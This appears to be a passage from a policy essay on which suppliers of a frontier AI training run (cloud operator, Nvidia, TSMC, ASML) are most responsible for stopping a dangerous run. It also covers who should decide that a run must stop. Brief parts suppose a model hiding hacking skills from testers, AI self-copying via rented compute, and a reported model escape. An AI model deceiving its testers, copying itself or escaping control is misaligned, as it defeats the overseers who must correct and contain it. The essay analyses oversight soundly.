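| Chip designer (Nvidia) | Sometimes the customer, seldom the run | Barely, apart from spare parts | Hard, though AMD, Google and Amazon design rival chips | Two | Not after delivery | Sometimes, if it has financed the customer |
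| Foundry (TSMC) | Orders for chips | Not at all | Very hard | Three | Not after delivery | No |
| Lithography maker (ASML) | Orders for machines | Not at all | Hardest, since nobody else makes its most advanced machines | Four | Not from existing chips | No |

Ranking the suppliers by proximity gives almost the reverse of ranking them by essentiality. The operator is the nearest to the finished model and the easiest to replace, while ASML is the furthest away and has no substitute. Lepora and Goodin count both proximity and centrality towards the size of a contribution, but their formula has no fixed weights for them. Whether the operator or ASML ranks first therefore depends on whether someone cares mainly about proximity or essentiality.

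Distance reduces a supplier's responsibility by making it much harder to know which training run to worry about, but it doesn't make the supplier's contribution smaller. Suppose chips made with ASML's machines end up in 1,000 large training runs, one of which is dangerous. The chance that ASML has helped with a dangerous run is then close to 100%, even though any particular run is very unlikely to be the dangerous one.

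Essentiality also has to be judged act by act, because Lepora and Goodin are assessing acts. Frontier training depends on ASML selling machines at all, but hardly on any one sale. Chip factories could use other machines if ASML refused to sell one, but if it refused to sell any, it would eventually deprive phone makers, carmakers and hospitals of chips too. The operator can refuse to host a particular training run while harming far fewer other people. So although ASML is more essential as a firm, the operator can target this run far more precisely.

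This comparison supports ranking the operator as the most responsible supplier, but only for a run that it hosts. A mere landlord would know less about the run, and a parent company that trains its own model would be more than a supplier. Lepora and Goodin would call it a co-principal, meaning that it commits the wrong itself.

### Reasons to put the operator first

An operator contributes to a training run for as long as it hosts it. In a cluster of 100,000 accelerators running at 40% of their peak speed, each day of hosting adds about 3.5 × 10^24 operations to the run. Nvidia decided once whether to sell the chips, based on what it knew then, but the operator can reconsider every day. If it learns something alarming, its ignorance when it signed the contract does not excuse it for continuing. The promise it made by signing is a reason to carry on, but not a reason to expose other people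 to a serious danger.

But the power company also contributes every second. If it supplies a whole region, it may not know that a training run is taking place. Continuous supply matters morally when the supplier also knows enough to have a reason to reconsider, and the cloud operator is much more likely to know that much.

A second argument assigns responsibility to whoever had the last opportunity to prevent the harm, an idea with a long history in accident law. In the English case *Davies v. Mann* (1842), a man tied his donkey's front feet together and left it on a public road, where a wagon ran it over. Claimants whose own carelessness had contributed to an accident then normally got nothing. The court still allowed the owner compensation, because the driver could have avoided the donkey by going at a sensible speed. Lawyers later called this the doctrine of last clear chance, under which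 whoever carelessly missed the final opportunity to avoid the accident bears the loss.

The cloud operator seems to have the last clear chance to prevent harm, because it can stop the run long after the chip makers have finished their work. But the legal doctrine of last clear chance is a poor basis for ranking suppliers. Courts used it to decide between a careless victim and a careless defendant, and the people threatened by a dangerous model have not been careless. It also cleared everyone except the last person, which is hard to defend. A pharmacist who fails to notice a lethal prescription is at fault, but so is the doctor who wrote it. Most American states have since dropped the doctrine and divide damages according to each side's fault.

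The developer also has a later chance than the operator to prevent harm. It can halt the run whenever the operator could, and after training ends it can still decide not to release the model. The last-chance argument therefore shows only that an operator that clearly could have stopped a danger can't defend itself by pointing to other firms' earlier mistakes.

In *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), Robert Goodin, Lepora's co-author, had already given a better account of why power creates duties. He argues that people's special duties to their children, patients or clients come from vulnerability, not from the promises and roles often used to explain them. Parents owe their children more than they owe strangers because the children's welfare depends so heavily on them. In general, the more someone's choices can affect another person's interests, the greater their responsibility to protect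 those interests.

Under Goodin's principle, an operator has a duty to the public because its choice affects how likely a dangerous model is to exist. The duty weakens as the operator's ability to delay the run shrinks. But the principle also applies to ASML and Nvidia, whose decisions will affect training for years, and to governments, which may not have contributed at all. It supports ranking the operator first only while a run is in progress. And because it concerns the duty to protect people, it can't be used to decide who deserves the most blame for what has already happened.

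Goodin adds that when people are vulnerable to the choices of a group, its members should organise to protect them. An operator that others could replace may prevent very little by refusing a dangerous run, but if five operators could prevent it together, each has a duty to try to reach an agreement with the others.

The United Nations has a more practical version of this idea in its Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. The principles tell companies to use their leverage, meaning their ability to change the behaviour of a firm that is doing harm. A company that contributes to a harm should end its own contribution and use its leverage to reduce whatever harm remains. A company whose products are merely linked to the harm through a business relationship should also use its leverage, and should try to gain more if it has too little,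 for example by offering the other firm incentives or acting together with other companies.

If none of that works, the company should consider ending the relationship, after weighing the harm that leaving could do to people. If it stays, it should be able to show that it is still trying to reduce the harm, and be prepared to accept the consequences for its reputation and finances. An operator that keeps hosting a run after discovering weak safeguards would therefore need to show what it had asked the developer to change and what had happened since.

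The principles are not binding law, and they were written with harms such as forced labour and unsafe factories in mind. They apply less easily to a small chance of a catastrophe, although the right to life is plainly at stake. They are useful here because their concept of leverage covers everything between doing nothing and stopping a run. An operator has plenty of leverage before it signs a contract, and during a run it may have more than any other supplier. Before the operator buys its chips, however, Nvidia may have more leverage than the operator.

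### Reasons to doubt the ranking

The developer knows more than the operator and can act faster. A developer with a system like OpenAI's can halt a single run in seconds without disturbing its other work. Calling the operator the "most responsible link" is therefore misleading, although its rank among suppliers doesn't change. The operator's power to stop a run matters mainly when the developer won't stop it.

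Lepora and Goodin say a helper can be more to blame than the main wrongdoer. In one of their examples, Sam forces Jim to shoot a woman by threatening to kill Jim's wife. Jim does the worse thing, but Sam is more to blame because Jim acted under duress. A cloud operator would be more to blame than a developer only if it put the developer under comparable pressure, and a contract that makes the developer pay for idle machines is much weaker pressure than that.

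A further objection is that an irreplaceable supplier could achieve far more by refusing than a cloud operator could. A developer turned away by an operator may restart within weeks, but if TSMC stopped making chips for that developer's suppliers, the developer might have nowhere else to go for years. If responsibility depends on how much good a refusal would do, the size of the effect matters as well as its speed. A foundry's refusal would come too late for the current run, but it could affect every run the developer planned for the end of the decade.

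TSMC could cut off a careless developer only if it knew far in advance which developer would be careless and could stop the chips from reaching that developer through someone else. These are real problems of information and targeting, but they become much less serious if upstream firms learn who uses their chips and attach conditions to their sales.

An operator can also know how large a run is without knowing that it is dangerous, and in Lepora and Goodin's formula neither kind of knowledge substitutes for the other. If an operator knows everything about its contribution but could not have discovered that the run was wrong, its responsibility is zero, the same as that of a foundry that knows nothing. The operator's billing records raise its rank only because it can use them to identify whom to ask, and because it has an opportunity to ask.

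Ranking firms by their power to stop a run would reward any firm that avoids having that power. An operator could reduce its responsibility by promising never to suspend a customer, and a chip designer could do so by leaving out any means of switching off its chips. A firm that kept an emergency switch would then rank as more responsible than one that had removed it.

The Privy Council in London, then the highest court for Canadian cases, dealt with a similar problem in *British Columbia Electric Railway v. Loach* (1916). A railway company had sent out an electric car with a faulty brake. The driver saw a cart on the crossing in time to stop, but the brake did not hold, and a man in the cart died. The company could argue that it had no chance to avoid the accident once its driver saw the cart. The court held it liable anyway, because its own earlier negligence had deprived it of that chance.

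The same reasoning suggests judging suppliers by the power they could reasonably have had. But a firm can have good reasons not to acquire a power. A switch that let Nvidia turn off its chips anywhere in the world would be a major target for hackers and hostile governments, so Nvidia is not obviously at fault for not building one.

Ranking the operator first does not reduce Nvidia's responsibility or the developer's, because responsibility is not a fixed amount that firms divide among themselves. If two lifeguards look at their phones while a swimmer drowns, the fact that there were two of them does not halve the blame each deserves. Courts do divide damages, but that is because the victim should be paid only once. The operator could rank first by a small margin in a chain where several firms bear a great deal of responsibility.

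### What Nvidia can ask of cloud firms

The argument for ranking cloud operators as most responsible depends on the assumption that upstream firms neither know about a training run nor can stop it. Events in the second half of 2026 cast doubt on part of that assumption.

In July Nvidia introduced the AI Compute Partnership to help smaller cloud firms borrow money. As The American Bazaar's *Nvidia pauses AI cloud financing deals amid control, antitrust concerns* (2026) explains, Nvidia agreed to rent back computing power that the firms could not sell, in return for a share of their revenue. In late August *The Wall Street Journal* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Nvidia had paused some of these deals. Reuters added that Nvidia had told some cloud firms they could rent the chips only to customers it approved. Nvidia had also signalled that it preferred the capacity to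 go to several smaller AI firms rather than one large buyer.

Some cloud firms objected that they should be free to choose their customers. Nvidia's employees worried about how much control the company would have over other businesses and about attracting the attention of competition regulators.

Nvidia denied that it had paused the scheme. Its spokesperson said the business model was "still in place" and "continues to evolve due to high demand". Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash* points out that the report said only that Nvidia had put some deals on hold, not that it had abandoned the scheme. Nvidia's statement is compatible with some deals being on hold, and it doesn't address the claim, made by anonymous sources, that Nvidia wanted to approve customers.

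If the reports are accurate, Nvidia, a chip designer, tried to decide who could use its chips after it had sold them. It had promised to pay for machines that went unused, so it could ask for a say in who used them. Nvidia had commercial reasons for wanting a variety of customers, and nobody has reported that it wanted to keep chips away from careless developers. But a condition about safety would work the same way as one about size.

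Nvidia has a similar opportunity with at least one frontier developer. The American Bazaar reports that Nvidia separately agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion to help OpenAI lease computing infrastructure. Before signing, a guarantor can ask questions such as how the developer halts a run and when it last tested the system.

In the autumn, the *Financial Times* reported, citing five people, that Nvidia had told cloud firms to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese companies (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports*). Nvidia's sales staff gave the instruction verbally, and it applied only to new contracts. Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied this.

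Nvidia has also begun to collect information about where its chips are. In December 2025 it previewed monitoring software, now called Fleet Intelligence, that cloud firms could choose to install. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA Previews GPU Fleet Monitoring Service for AI Data Centers* (2025) reported Nvidia's assurance that the service contained no hardware tracking technology or kill switches. Less than a year later, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* cited a Bloomberg report that cloud firms in the region had to register with the system to become official Nvidia partners. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require all non-American "neoclouds", newer cloud firms that specialise in AI, to use the software to verify the identity and location of their chips, so that American officials can check for smuggling.

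Nvidia could eventually use the software to learn more than where a chip is. Nvidia says the software sends readings from each machine, including power consumption and temperature, to a portal that Nvidia hosts, where the cloud firm can see how busy its chips are. Rahman and Tajdari used readings of this kind to distinguish training from other work with about 98% accuracy. If Nvidia had permission to analyse the data, it might recognise a large training run on machines it had sold months before.

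For now this is only a possibility. The cloud firms manage the data, and the software covers a little over 100,000 data-centre chips, fewer than half the number at SpaceX's Colossus 1. Nvidia also cannot use the software to stop anything, because it only reads from the chips and cannot change how they operate. The premise that upstream firms cannot stop a run in progress therefore still seems true of Nvidia. But a chip designer can keep some influence after delivery, and if it doesn't know what its chips are doing, that is increasingly by choice.

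The cloud firms' resistance also matters. A chip designer with such a large market share could abuse a right to approve customers, for instance by favouring developers it has invested in. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, quotes a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company with a hub in Malaysia, who fears that new American export rules could slow business with honest customers who have already passed background checks. These concerns are reasons to limit what Nvidia may demand, but they don't show that it lacks influence.

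### A run that becomes alarming on day 50

Suppose a developer has rented 100,000 accelerators for a 90-day training run. On day 50, its tests suggest that the model is learning to break into well-defended computer systems and to hide this from its testers. An employee publishes the results, and by the afternoon the developer and all its suppliers believe that finishing the run would be dangerous. They all now know the same things about the danger, so any difference in their duties that day must come from what they can do.

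The developer can halt the run within a minute, then secure or delete the latest checkpoint, which is already the result of about 1.7 × 10^26 operations of training. It is responsible for the whole run, including any weak precautions during the first 50 days. If it continues, it also commits a more serious wrong than before, because it can no longer say that it didn't know.

The operator should first ask the developer to stop. If the developer agrees, the run ends without a breach of contract, and the developer probably continues to pay. If the developer refuses, the operator can suspend the cluster. If 40 days of training remain, moving to another cloud takes 14 days, and only half the old capacity is available there, the run would finish 54 days late. But asking first warns the developer that a suspension may follow, and the developer can copy its checkpoint to another cloud in about 20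 minutes. An operator with reason to distrust the developer might therefore give it very little time to answer.

A rough calculation shows what is at stake. Suppose there is now one chance in 100 that the model will cause a disaster that kills a million people, which makes 10,000 expected deaths. Suppose also that 30% of the risk comes from the day-50 checkpoint and would remain even if training stopped. The other 7,000 expected deaths depend on finishing the run. If the developer agrees to stop for good, all 7,000 are avoided. If the operator has to suspend it, with an 80% chance that another operator steps in and a delay that removes 5% of the risk, the expected saving is:

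7,000 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 1,680 lives

At $10 million a life, that is worth $16.8 billion. The operator would lose $288 million in rent over the remaining 40 days if it found no other tenant, and would have to pay any damages for breaking the contract. Clearly, it should suspend the run if the developer refuses to stop, even though persuading the developer would do about four times as much good. If it keeps hosting the run, it is responsible for doing so knowingly from day 50. Before then, it is responsible only for what it would have learned by asking reasonable questions.

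Nvidia can't switch off the chips, and withholding spare parts would probably do little in 40 days. It could threaten to sell the developer no more chips until the run stops, which would be a serious threat to a firm already planning its next models. It could also offer to pay the operator for the idle cluster, as it agreed to do for unsold capacity in its partnership scheme. Paying the whole $288 million would remove much of the operator's financial reason for hesitating, and would take about 0.3% of the $96.2 billion in revenue that The American Bazaar reports for Nvidia's latest quarter. Nvidia is responsible for whether it uses this influence, but it is not to blame for having sold the chips unless it should have foreseen the danger at the time.

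TSMC could refuse to make more chips for this developer's suppliers, but this would not reduce the supply to data centres for months, because chips take that long to make and deliver. ASML's influence is even less direct. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that the company can remotely disable its most advanced machines, which would stop a factory from making new chips but would not affect existing ones. Both firms could also speak out publicly or put pressure on their customers. They bear little responsibility for this run, but if the developer finished it and began planning a larger one, they would have a reason to reconsider next year's orders.

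On day 50, the operator has a stronger duty to act than any other supplier, because it alone can interrupt this run while leaving almost everyone else unaffected. It would be less clear which supplier had the strongest duty if the same news had arrived a year earlier, before anyone had built the cluster. Nvidia, the operator's own supplier, could then have made the chip sale conditional on better safeguards, and might have had more influence than the operator.

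Lepora and Goodin judge an act by what someone could reasonably have expected at the time. An operator that suspended a training run on good evidence would therefore have acted rightly even if the model turned out to be harmless, although the operator might owe the developer a great deal of money.

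## Who should decide that a run must stop

On day 50 of that example, everyone agreed that the run was dangerous. In a real dispute the developer would probably deny it, and somebody would have to decide who was right. The operator's ability to stop the run doesn't make it the right judge. An electricity company could cut off power to a drug maker whose research it thought reckless, but few people would want it to. The electricity company may know little about drugs, nobody chose it to regulate them, and the drug maker would get no chance to explain itself.

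An operator can argue that it owns the machines and that a business may generally choose its customers. This is a good argument when the customer can easily go elsewhere, because the operator is then deciding only what it will take part in. When the customer has nowhere else to go, the operator is deciding whether anyone builds the model, which is more like a regulator's role. A shortage of machines therefore makes a refusal more effective but harder to defend as a private choice.

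### Objections to a private veto

There is no agreed standard for how dangerous a run must be before someone stops it. Anthropic alone proposed three tests for government intervention within six months. In June 2026, its *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that governments should be able to block the release of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* describes a confidential draft bill, leaked in October, that set the threshold at $1 billion in damage or 50 deaths or serious injuries. By the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted a test based on whether a model's safeguards had kept up with its abilities. An operator would have to choose its own standard, and the customer might not learn what it was until its machines were shut off. Musk's remark about reclaiming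 computing power from an AI that harms humanity did not make clear what standard would apply or who would judge.

The customer may also have a good answer to the accusation. An alarming test result might come from an early version of the model, or the customer might have switched off the safeguards for the test. But a hearing takes time, and a dishonest customer could use that time to copy its checkpoints.

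American federal courts have a procedure for this kind of conflict between speed and fairness. A judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, but the order normally lasts no more than 14 days. Whoever asked for it usually has to put up money to compensate the other side if the order turns out to be wrongful. An operator could likewise pause a run first, hear the developer within days, and pay for the lost time if the pause was a mistake.

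Rivalry is a harder problem, because Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX all train their own models. Each could gain by delaying a customer's model and could use the freed machines itself, so even an honest decision to stop a run would look suspicious. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for everyone to slow down. The same doubt applies to a cloud operator that competes with its customer.

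To judge a run, an operator would need the developer's test results and perhaps details of its methods, which a developer would be very reluctant to show an operator that is also a competitor. An independent evaluator could solve much of this problem. Amodei reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have the same kind of access as employees. Such an evaluator could keep the evidence confidential and tell the operator only whether the developer had met a safety condition.

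The last objection is that people who use the developer's existing models have no say in the operator's decision. They may lose a service they depend on, as Railway's users did, unless the operator switches off only the training machines.

### Continuing to serve is also a decision

An operator that says it has no right to judge a run must still decide whether to keep its machines running. If it keeps them running, it in effect accepts the judgement of the developer, which has a much stronger interest than the operator in finishing the model. The people exposed to the risk have no say in that decision or in what standard of danger applies.

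An operator needs more justification for stopping a run than for letting it continue, because the law generally allows the developer to train its model and the operator has promised to supply the machines. A short pause needs less justification than ending the contract, because the developer can recover from it. The operator also has to consider that nobody could undo the feared disaster if it happened.

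The objections therefore support limiting how an operator intervenes more than they support ruling out intervention. A landlord may break down a tenant's door to put out a fire, but not because he suspects the tenant will start one some day. An operator can reasonably act first and explain afterwards when a model is attacking other companies' computers from the operator's site. If the worry is that a model may become dangerous in two months, the operator has time to ask somebody with a better claim to decide.

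### The operator as an intermediary

Heim and colleagues avoid part of this difficulty by placing the operator between the developer and the government. They compare the operator to an airline, which must check passengers' identities, keep records and refuse boarding in specified cases. An airline can do this without deciding for itself who is a danger to the country.

"Governing Through the Cloud" (2024) gives operators four roles. The first is securing the site and its network so that nobody steals the model or disrupts the service. According to the paper, ordinary protections, combined with the customer's own, were probably enough at the time against opportunistic attackers but not against persistent, well-funded experts. An operator can do this job without taking a view on whether the run should continue.

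As a record keeper, the operator stores basic information about who used its machines and how much they used. Heim and colleagues think the operator should often share these records only when authorities lawfully request them, but that regulators might want very large training runs reported automatically. After an accident, investigators could use the records to trace who trained the model.

As a verifier, the operator compares the customer's claims with what its machines did. If a developer declared that it had trained several small models instead of one large one, the operator would check whether the pattern of use fit that claim. The operator could also refuse to give a developer access to a cluster until the developer proved that it had notified the government of a planned run. Operators would need to report in a common format, because a developer could otherwise stay below a threshold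 by dividing its work among several operators.

Enforcing means restricting a customer's access, from slowing down one job to closing the whole account. Heim and colleagues keep this role separate from verifying, so the firm that collects the evidence doesn't also have to decide how to respond to it. A government might order a stop based on intelligence the operator never saw, or respond to a violation the operator found with something milder than a shutdown.

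But they would also let operators put safety conditions in their own terms of service and enforce them without waiting for a regulator. Operators would still hold a private veto, but customers would at least know the rules before signing.

### Knowing the customer

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, had already proposed a narrower plan, based on the rules that require banks to identify their clients. At the time, American cloud firms did not have to verify a customer's identity before renting out advanced AI machines.

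Under the plan, the government would set a threshold in total operations. Operators would verify the identity of any customer above it, look for fraud, keep records and report customers who matched the government's risk profiles. The government could also require operators to turn some customers away. It would revise the threshold regularly as training became more efficient.

Oracle would learn nothing new about OpenAI from the scheme. It would be more useful against a shell company that rented a large cluster for somebody else. Egan and Heim also considered that the customer might be an AI model trying to rent machines to copy itself, so they wanted operators to make sure that each account belonged to a real legal entity. That concern is easier to take seriously after what OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

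Strict rules in one country might push training runs into another. Heim and colleagues accept that their scheme depends on other countries adopting something similar. Egan and Heim warn that a blanket ban on Chinese customers would take business from American cloud firms while China developed its own capacity or found access elsewhere.

The risk that developers will move abroad depends on the rule and the size of the run. An honest developer has little reason to move because its host asks for identification, but it might move if a regulator could stop its run. Smaller runs can move more easily, so the risk grows as better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to train a given model. A country's rules can also apply abroad, if the law covers the foreign data centres of operators whose parent companies are based there.

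### What the law has asked of operators

The US executive order of October 2023 adopted part of this idea. Besides its reporting rules for large runs and clusters, it directed the Commerce Department to make cloud firms report any foreign customer that rented machines to train a large model that could be used in cyberattacks.

The department proposed a rule in January 2024 that would have required American cloud firms to identify their foreign customers and the people who ultimately owned the accounts, and to report a covered training run within 15 days. The department could also have restricted or banned accounts belonging to particular foreigners or from particular countries. The rule would not have applied to American customers such as OpenAI or Anthropic.

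President Trump revoked the 2023 order on his first day back in office in January 2025. The proposed rule also rested on an order he had signed in January 2021 about foreign hackers' use of American clouds, so the proposal kept part of its legal basis. No final rule appears to have followed.

California came closer to regulating operators directly. SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, covered anyone who ran a computing cluster and rented a customer enough of it to train a "covered model". Broadly, this meant a model that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. The operator would have had to identify the customer and its business purpose, assess whether the customer intended to train such a model, and repeat the check before each further use on that scale. The operator would also have had to keep records for seven years and show them to the state's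 attorney general on request.

The operator would also have had to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" of any machines the customer was using to train or run models. An analysis by the California Assembly lists this among the bill's know-your-customer requirements, but it goes well beyond checking who a customer is. The bill did not specify when an operator should shut down a customer's machines, who could order a shutdown, or what evidence would be enough. Developers would have had to consider whether shutting down their own models would disrupt critical infrastructure, but the section on cluster operators contained no such requirement.

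The penalties for operators were small: up to $50,000 for a first violation and up to $10 million in total for related violations. An operator earns $50,000 from a cluster of 100,000 accelerators in about ten minutes. The attorney general could also have asked a court for an injunction, which would probably have worried a large operator more than the fines.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He argued that its focus on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He objected to the bill's general approach and did not single out the shutdown clause.

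The state laws that followed regulate developers. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, covers firms that train frontier models and places the heaviest duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 also focus on large frontier developers. None of the three appears to place a duty on a firm just for renting out the machines. Google has duties under the California law as the developer of its own models, but hosting Anthropic's models doesn't add to them.

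The California law gives an operator the option of reporting a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office, which must accept reports from members of the public as well as from developers. But the law does not require an operator to report anything, so a report could breach a confidentiality clause like the one in CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI. The law's whistleblower protections cover only certain employees of frontier developers, so an engineer at the cloud firm would have to rely on more general laws.

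Apart from the export rules on military uses, an American operator has almost no legal duty concerning the safety of a customer's training run. CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI allows it to suspend service to obey a court or a regulator, but no American regulator has a clear power to order a training run to stop because the model may be dangerous.

### What the 2026 proposals would change

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed in July by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing the industry down. The signatories include Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The statement argues that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. It does not mention cloud operators, although compute accounting is an obvious candidate for one of the tools.

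*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) goes further and outlines a law. Developers would have to assess the risks of their models, allow outside tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also limit how quickly AI could help build its successors, and would slow frontier progress more generally. According to *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026), the government could block a training run inside a company as well as a release, through a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Parekh compares this to a licence to train. He mentions no role for cloud operators.

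Part of the reason may be the kind of limit Amodei has chosen. In September he suggested either capping the computing power that developers use to improve their models' capabilities, or blocking models whose capabilities had passed a threshold without matching safeguards. He now prefers the second. Operators could have used their billing records to help police a cap, though they would have struggled to distinguish research on capabilities from other work. A capability threshold depends on test results, which the developer and its evaluators hold. The operator would then matter mainly if the developer disobeyed, because the government could order the operator to switch off the machines.

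Anthropic has also taken voluntary steps that a cloud operator could do little to verify. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. An operator can't see whether Anthropic is waiting, because that depends on what the model is being used for. *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also postponed the first stage of training for its next model from November until at least January. An operator could confirm that delay if Anthropic left a reserved cluster idle, but probably not if Anthropic used the machines for other work.

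Other proposals don't go as far as Amodei's. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft bill that would give AI firms a duty of care, let the government block the release of unsafe models, and override state AI laws. OpenAI's leaders published an essay on the same day as Amodei's that called for shared limits on capability but, as Parekh notes, gave the government no role in enforcing them.

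### When the government wants a customer dropped

A government with the power to stop training could also misuse that power. In early 2026 Anthropic wanted assurances that the US military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions. On 27 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced on X that the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

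Amazon, Google and Microsoft all do business with the military. Read literally, the announcement would have forced them to stop selling access to Claude and to stop renting Anthropic the machines it uses to train its models.

The formal notice in early March was much narrower. According to Anthropic, it covered only the use of Claude in work under Pentagon contracts. Microsoft's lawyers concluded that the company could keep working with Anthropic on other projects. Google and Amazon announced that customers could keep using Claude outside defence work, and Microsoft filed a court brief supporting Anthropic. None of the three is known to have withdrawn any computing power. CoreWeave and SpaceX took Anthropic on as a customer in April and May, while the designation was still before the courts.

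In August, a federal court in California found that the designation under one law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on 25 September, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under another law. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

The cloud firms had commercial reasons to keep supporting Anthropic, since it was a very large customer and Amazon and Google owned part of it. A small operator that depended on military contracts might have cut Anthropic off as soon as it read the post. The large firms were helped by the fact that the government had to use a particular legal power, in writing, and their lawyers could see that the power had limits. CoreWeave's promise to help OpenAI challenge an order looks like an obstacle to safety when the order is justified, but it would be valuable protection against an order like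 Hegseth's.

### Three ways to decide

The operator could stop a run at its own discretion, when a condition in its contract with the developer is met, or when a public body orders it to.

| | Operator's discretion | Triggers in the contract | Public order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Minutes, once managers agree | Minutes, if the trigger is clear | Days or weeks, unless the law allows emergency orders |
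| Knowledge | Bills, telemetry and news | Also whatever the developer must report | Potentially test results and evidence from several companies |
| Accountability | A claim for damages afterwards | Terms that the customer accepted and a court can interpret | Published reasons, appeals and elected officials |
| Risk of abuse | Harming a rival or giving in to pressure | Vague triggers, or ones so weak that they never apply | Punishing a developer for political reasons |

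Discretion is quick, but it is unreliable when a developer can approach several operators. Suppose five operators judge a dangerous run independently, and each has an 80% chance of recognising the danger and refusing. The chance that all five refuse is:

0.8^5 ≈ 33%

An operator therefore agrees to host the run about two times in three, because only one has to get it wrong. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg describe the general problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016): when any one of several well-meaning people can act alone, the most optimistic is likely to do so, even if the rest are right to hold back. Real operators read the same news, so their judgements would not be independent and they would all refuse together more often than this, but the outcome would still depend on the most lenient operator.

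A public body that was right as often as each operator would stop the dangerous run 80% of the time, since its order would bind every operator in the country. But its mistakes would bind them too. Suppose the public body and each operator have a 10% chance of wrongly condemning a safe run. All five operators would make that mistake together only once in 100,000 cases, whereas the public body would make it once in ten. This is a strong reason to give developers a quick appeal and to make orders expire unless the body renews them.

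Contract triggers work best for events that both sides can recognise, such as a confirmed escape or a failed test of the halt system. In the escape on 20 September, OpenAI's run continued for more than two and a half hours after the alert. If the host had also received the alert, and the contract had required it to isolate the network when a run was still going half an hour later, the host could have ended the escape about two hours sooner without having to decide how dangerous the model was.

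However, a developer can look for an operator with weaker contract terms, and if both companies prefer to ignore a trigger for stopping a run, the public has no right to enforce it. A law could fix this by requiring the same minimum clause in every contract for a very large cluster and letting an independent evaluator invoke it.

A contract trigger is therefore the best of the three designs for an escape in progress, because a public body would usually be too slow and an operator acting alone would be guessing. A public body has the best claim to decide whether a developer may train a much more capable model, since that decision affects everyone and nobody has to make it within the hour. The operator should use its own discretion only in emergencies that the contract did not foresee, and it should then stop as little as it can, give its reasons and let someone independent review them.

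Even if a public authority could order a run to stop, operators would still bear some responsibility. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that AI companies should be liable for failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with every regulation. If courts applied the same principle to cloud operators, one that noticed a serious danger could not defend itself merely by saying that nobody had ordered it to act. No American agency currently has clear authority to give such an order.
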